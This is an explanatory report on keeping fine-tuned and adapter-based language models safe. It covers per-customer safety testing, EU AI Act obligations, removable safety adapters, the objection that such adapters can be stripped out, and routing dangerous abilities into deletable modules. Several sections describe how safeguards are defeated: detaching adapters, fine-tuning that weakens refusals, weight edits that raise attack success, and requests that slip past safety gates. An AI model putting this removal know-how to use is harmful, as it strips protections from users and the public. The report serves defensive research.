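If a provider has 500 customers and tests each one's adapter after a quarterly update, it does 2,000 test runs a year. With a fixed set of 1,840 prompts, that means generating and judging about 3.7 million answers. Replacing the base model adds another 500 runs at once. The fixed set also doesn't test whether the bank's assistant refuses to recommend funds, so each customer needs some tests of its own.

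Grouping customers is the easiest way to reduce the number of runs. If the 500 customers share ten standard policies, the provider needs 40 runs a year. Small differences can go in each customer's system prompt. A prompt and an adapter can interact, so the provider should still run a short test on each pair it deploys.

The provider also needs a minimum standard that no customer's adapter may lower. A customer could ask for a stricter assistant or for more violent stories, but not for help with building weapons. The law sets part of this standard. From December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and no customer contract can permit them.

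A customer's policy can fall below the floor unintentionally, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A sound rule is to compare every revision with the base model and hold back any whose attack success rate is clearly higher. With 1,840 prompts and a standard error of about 1.6 points, a limit of two standard errors (about 3.2 points) would hold back about 46 revisions a year that are no worse than the base model, which the provider can clear by testing them again. A real rise of 2 points would usually pass.

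Comparing each revision only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. Four quarterly rises of 2 points could each pass, leaving the adapter 8 points worse at the end of the year. The provider should also run a filter that applies the floor to every customer's requests, so that a loosened adapter isn't the only protection.

### What a host can check before a fine-tune goes live

A host can check a customer's adapter at three levels. The easiest to check is compatibility. The service in *MinT*, for example, rejects a revision whose rank, target matrices or file layout don't match the base model in memory. Such checks prevent broken deployments but don't test the adapter's behavior.

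If the customer trained the adapter on the host's own service, the host can next read the training data. This was the most useful single tool for Egler and colleagues' agent. Even with all its tools, though, the agent missed almost half of the harmful training jobs at a low false-alarm rate, so finding nothing harmful in the data isn't enough to show that an adapter is safe.

The last level is to run the floor tests on the adapter and base model together before the router accepts the revision. The tests matter most when customers bring adapters trained elsewhere, as Together AI allows, because the host then has no training data to inspect. If a customer can replace the adapter without triggering the tests again, the earlier result doesn't cover the replacement. The host should therefore tie its approval to one unchangeable revision and make the router reject all others.

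### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market is the model's provider. The provider must document the model, give companies that build on it information about its abilities and limits, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

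Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't become the provider of a new one. For it to become one, the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

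Modifiers often don't know that figure. When they don't, the guidelines set fixed thresholds, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. These are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Adapters fall far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment. Training an adapter for a model with 8 billion weights, with three passes over 9,000 examples of 500 word fragments each, takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold is about 50,000 times that. Even the 2,000 training runs in the example above would together reach about 4% of it.

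Computing power is a poor measure of risk here, because a rank-1 adapter can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The test of significant change leaves some room to treat such a case differently, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each case needs its own assessment. It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

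If a modifier crosses the threshold, its duties cover only the modification, meaning the changes it made and the new training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company below the threshold counts as the provider in one case, when it puts the model into a product in the EU even though the original developer has explicitly excluded use there. A company that builds on an open-weight model should therefore check the license for this exclusion before it works out whether it crosses the threshold.

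The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That later deadline applies to many of the open models that people attach adapters to.

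A company below the threshold can still have duties because of how it uses the model. The Act classes software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit as high-risk, however little training went into it. That classification would apply if the bank used its adapter to decide who gets a loan.

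## Putting safety in a part that can be removed

A provider could also put its minimum safety standard in an adapter that would handle dangerous requests for every customer. Engineers could improve the adapter without changing the base model. But anyone who can attach it can also leave it off, leaving only the safety behavior that the developer trained into the base model.

### Mixing two sets of scores

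Krishna and colleagues published their design, Disentangled Safety Adapters, in June 2025. In its basic form the adapter is a small second network, not a LoRA update. It reads the base model's internal state while the base model runs, and never changes that state. Both networks give a score to every possible next word, and the software mixes the scores:

p = softmax(λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter)

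Here z_base and z_adapter are the two lists of scores, λ is a number from 0 to 1, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores the two words 3 and 1, and the adapter scores them 0 and 4.

| λ | Mixed score for "Sure" | Mixed score for "Sorry" | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
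| 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2% |

At λ = 1 the answer is exactly what the base model would have given alone. An operator can change λ at any time without training anything. Mixing in scores from a LoRA-adapted model also works, but it takes two full runs of the model because LoRA changes the internal state that the base model would have used.

Krishna and colleagues ran the safety tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model without explicit safety training, so any added safety had to come from the adapter. The small adapter on its own, at its best setting of λ = 0.4, cut the score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, by only 45% and kept 91% of the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Lower settings quickly made the writing worse. Ordinary LoRA training on the same data cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score.

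The better result came from adding a second small adapter that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. The software sets λ to 1 for safe requests, so the base model answers alone, and to 0 for unsafe ones. The table shows the scores for this setup.

| | MT-Bench (higher is better) | General knowledge, % | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone (λ = 1) | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
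| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Classifier and small adapter | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Classifier and retrained copy of the last two layers | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

The small adapter with the classifier reduced the StrongREJECT score by 93%, matching LoRA, and by the paper's count kept 98% of the base model's MT-Bench score. It added less than 2% to the computing needed for each answer. The classifier also needs less computing than a separate filter. On a set of unsafe user requests, its best version had an AUC of 0.93 or 0.94 on four other base models, about as good as a filter as large as the base model, which doubles the computing.

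Part of the 93% may reflect bad writing. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers as well as refusals, as Krishna and colleagues point out about an earlier version of their adapter. At λ = 0 the small network answers flagged requests by itself, and its writing is weakest at that setting. The JailbreakBench result suggests most of the improvement is real, but a user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake would get one of these weaker answers.

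The classifier also controls whether the adapter has any effect. If it marks a dangerous request as safe, λ is 1 and the user gets Zephyr-7B with no added safety, just as if the adapter had been deleted.

### Setting the strength from the request

*CLEAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to an ordinary LoRA adapter, with a strength that varies smoothly:

h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

Here h is the input to a layer, ΔW is the safety update, and g(x) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the request x. The system first runs the base model on the request with the adapter off. A small network called the gate, with about 664,000 weights, then computes g(x) from the model's internal state at three layers. The system writes the whole answer with the adapter scaled by g(x).

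The gate learned from about 262,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful. Training gave extra weight to disguised harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound dangerous. The adapter learned only from harmful requests paired with safe answers, so it didn't need to learn to handle other requests.

The table compares the base models with two ways of using a safety adapter. All figures are percentages.

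| | Base model | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | |
| Attack success rate | 32.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.80 | 6.40 | 4.80 |
| School math score | 75.06 | 66.72 | 73.46 |
| **Gemma-2-2B-it** | | | |
| Attack success rate | 9.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.80 | 4.40 | 9.60 |
| School math score | 46.47 | 38.21 | 41.62 |

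Leaving the adapter on for every request lowered Llama's math score by more than 8 points, and the gate reduced that loss to 1.6 points. But Gemma refused twice as many harmless requests with the gate as without any adapter, so the gate doesn't remove the trade-off.

It also makes mistakes. On Qwen2.5 models, its AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests rose from 0.78 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.96 at 7 billion. Even at 0.96, some harmful requests score lower than some harmless ones. According to *CLEAR*, unsafe requests with low scores can bypass the adapter, and new styles of jailbreak may too. The paper's tests covered single requests, not long conversations in which a user approaches a harmful goal in small steps.

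### The stripping objection

Faulty gates are a problem that better training can reduce. The stripping objection concerns someone who can turn the adapter off on purpose, and it has three steps:

1. The adapter holds the model's safety.
2. Whoever runs the model chooses what to load.
3. Therefore, whoever runs the model can run it without the safety.

How far step 1 is true depends on the base model. It fits Krishna and colleagues' experiment well, since Zephyr-7B alone was safe on only 15% of JailbreakBench requests. It fits *CLEAR* less well, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has safety training from its maker. Without the adapter, Llama complies with about a third of the harmful requests in the test but still refuses 88.5% of the unsafe requests in an easier one. Mou and colleagues also added their patches to models that already had some safety training. A developer can therefore train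 ordinary safety into the base model and use the adapter only for improvements, which limits what someone gains by detaching it.

Step 2 depends on the deployment setting, as the table shows.

| Setting | Who chooses what to load | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts its own model | The developer | Hardly any, unless someone steals the weights |
| A host serves many customers | The host, if its router enforces a fixed list | Little with enforcement, serious if a request can name any adapter or none |
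| A closed model runs on customers' devices | The developer, through the device's software | Little for ordinary users, more for people who can defeat the device's protections |
| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Full |

Krishna and colleagues recommend their design for streaming services and software on customers' devices, where computing power is limited. In both settings the developer usually controls the software that loads the adapter, so the objection matters little there. It matters far more for a company that wants to publish an unsafe base model with a separate safety adapter.

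A company in that position could merge a LoRA safety adapter into the base model before publishing, so users would receive a single set of weights with no separate adapter to remove. This works only if the original base stays private, because otherwise users can download that instead. Krishna and colleagues' adapter can't be merged because it is a separate network, not an update to the base model's weights.

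An operator can also leave out the adapter by accident, for instance by starting a server with the wrong settings. Safety behavior trained into the base model's weights can't be left out this way, so an operator who relies on a safety adapter should configure the server not to start without it.

### How much easier removal becomes

Defenders of safety adapters reply that people can also remove safety from ordinary weights by training the model further. Even harmless training can weaken safety by accident, as Wang and colleagues found with four simple tasks. Han and Takahashi cite earlier research in which deliberately altering the weights of Qwen chat models raised the attack success rate to as much as 80%.

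Once a developer has published the weights, no arrangement makes safety impossible to remove. The fair measure is how much less effort removal takes when safety is in an adapter. To measure this, researchers could build the same model with safety in an adapter and with safety in the main weights, choose an attack success rate, and record the time, money and skill needed to reach it without reducing the model's general ability.

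Detaching a safety adapter takes almost no effort and leaves the base model's abilities intact. Putting safety in an adapter therefore saves someone who wants to remove it roughly all the effort of removing it from ordinary weights. That makes little difference if built-in safety is easy to remove, but it will matter more if developers find ways to make it hard to remove.

Removing a model's safety behavior currently seems to take skilled people little effort, since ordinary fine-tuning of a small model takes only hours. But it doesn't always succeed. One public model in Han and Takahashi's set had been deliberately altered to refuse less, yet it scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original.

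Making safety easier to remove probably changes little for a determined expert with the weights. It matters more for people who would never fine-tune a model but would change a setting, such as a company whose safety adapter annoys its customers. Clearly, more people can change a setting than fine-tune a model, but it is much less clear how many of them would cause serious harm.

Separate adapters also have an advantage against accidental damage, because operators can attach them after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi's patch raised safety by about 8.5 points on average across the public models based on Llama-3.2-1B, which had lost 4.9 points. General ability and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. They don't claim that the patch withstands an attacker who has the weights. They also report risks in publishing it, since they built it with techniques that other researchers mostly use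 to weaken refusals.

### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

How much a model loses when someone removes its built-in safety depends partly on where that safety is stored in its weights. If most of it is in one small part, someone could remove that part and keep the model's other abilities, but if it is mixed in with those abilities, removing it should damage them too.

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA training puts safety in a part of its own, based on the SVD comparison they used to explain why their patches cost so little capability. If V₀ holds the input patterns that matter most to the original weights and V_Δ holds those of the safety update, the claim is that

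V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

The two sets of patterns are therefore at right angles, so the safety update should have little effect on an input that strongly activates the original weights.

Measurements of the models' internal states fit this account. The LoRA patch changed those states less than full fine-tuning did on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks, even though it made larger changes to the weights in most layers.

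The low overlap is weak evidence because random directions barely overlap either. With internal states of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096 = 0.016, and the largest of the 64 similarities in an eight-by-eight comparison is usually about 0.04. An update with no special relation to safety could therefore score almost as low as the LoRA patches did.

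For comparison, Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples, using Llama-3.1-8B. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety patch did, and both did more damage to general ability. Since all three used LoRA, the method alone can't explain the difference. The safety patch mainly learned to refuse, though, which may be easier to add than financial knowledge.

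*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It looks for a separate safety part in the weights, both layer by layer and across the whole model, and in the model's internal states. It also repeats the analysis with a different kind of safety training and checks whether general ability or excessive refusal could explain the results.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mou and colleagues examined safety they had just added to a model, while the other position concerns whether someone can isolate the safety a model already has. A new patch can sit in its own file and use patterns the base model rarely uses, while the base model's original safety is spread through weights that also do other work.

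Research on refusal gives mixed evidence on whether safety can be separated from the rest of a model. According to Han and Takahashi's review, some researchers found a single direction in the model's internal state that controls refusal. Others found several directions, or found that judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate. Fine-tuning can also shift these directions. Han and Takahashi's own patch had few side effects on the Llama models, but on the Qwen models it more often improved safety while worsening general ability and the handling of harmless requests. Safety may therefore be easier to separate in some model families than in others.

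Separability lets developers add safety to a model without harming its other abilities, but it would also let someone else remove that safety without harming those abilities.

### Making the dangerous part removable

A developer can avoid this problem by putting a dangerous ability, rather than the safeguards, in the removable part. Deleting that part then makes the model safer. People who download the rest can still choose what to load, but they won't have the dangerous part to attach.

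The difficulty is confining the ability to that part. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the direction in which to adjust every weight, so any weight may end up storing some of what the example teaches. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where this learning happens by setting multipliers for each example, usually 1 to let the gradient pass through a connection in the network or 0 to block it. The multipliers don't change the model's answer to the example, but only the chosen region learns from it.

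*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks the updates to individual weights instead. It divides the weights into a group to keep and a group to remove, and trains by three rules:

- On dangerous material, the whole model runs but only the removable weights change.
- On ordinary material, the software sets the removable weights to zero while the model runs, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
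- When training ends, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

The second rule protects ordinary abilities, which might otherwise come to rely on the part the developer plans to delete. The older method disturbed the gradients for other weights and still let some dangerous information into the weights that stay. Blocking weight updates directly fixes both problems.

Both methods need someone to sort the training data. If a dangerous document is labeled "ordinary", the second rule sends its contents into the weights that everyone receives.

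Moving knowledge out of a finished model is harder, because that knowledge is already in the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each word. The method adds experts to the model, trains the dangerous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology.

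With only the weight-blocking rule from *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model still scored 68.4% after the deletion. The rule kept new dangerous material out of the original experts but didn't remove what they had already learned. The method therefore adds one mechanism that removes that knowledge from the original experts and another that steers dangerous material toward the new ones. The first alone left a score of 70.2% and the second alone left 65.9%, so neither helped much by itself.

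Even with everything in place, deleting the experts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the remaining weights. A further cleanup step removed those points. A developer who retrofits a finished model therefore can't rely on deletion alone and has to test what remains.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) gets a firmer guarantee by controlling which data each part of the model is trained on. It starts with a model trained on public data. Each owner of private data then uses that data and the public model to train a separate module, and software combines the modules into one system. The design must work without anyone needing access to everyone's data, and removing an owner's module must completely remove that owner's data from the model. The guarantee holds because no other part learned from that data.

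A developer could put dangerous material in such a module, but the guarantee would cover only the data, not the ability. If the public data contains the same facts, or enough related ones to work them out, the model would still have them without the module. The developer also has to keep the module secret. Someone with suitable material could still train the ability back into published weights, though having to find that material first makes this much harder than changing a setting.

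### Leaving the material out altogether

A simpler option is never to train on the dangerous material. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced in October 2026 that it had left cyberattack data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding data. It planned to publish the model's weights by November 4 and said it didn't want to release open weights that would extend the limit of what any AI can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

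Moonshot had found that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

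According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the data prevented 9.5 points of a 57.2-point rise, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered version, but it is still a capable attacker, and nobody can recall an open model from people who have downloaded it.

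This test applied filtering late in development. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Kimi's blog announcement, so it started with whatever security knowledge K3 had learned. Filtering the original training data as well might have reduced the score further. General programming skill probably also accounts for much of the remaining score, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same abilities as writing and debugging one.

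A removable part has two practical advantages over filtering. First, one training run produces both a full model and a reduced one, so a developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one to vetted security teams through a hosted service. Second, the developer can measure the removed ability directly by testing the model before and after the deletion, whereas Moonshot had to train a second version to learn what the cuts had achieved.

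Filtering is safer in one respect, because it creates no dangerous module to steal. Both methods depend on correctly identifying the dangerous material, and neither can do much about an ability the model can learn from ordinary material. They should therefore work better for specific knowledge, such as the details of handling a pathogen, than for a general skill like hacking. For K3.1 Pro, removing a part that had learned only from the security data would probably have left most of the hacking ability in place, as filtering did.
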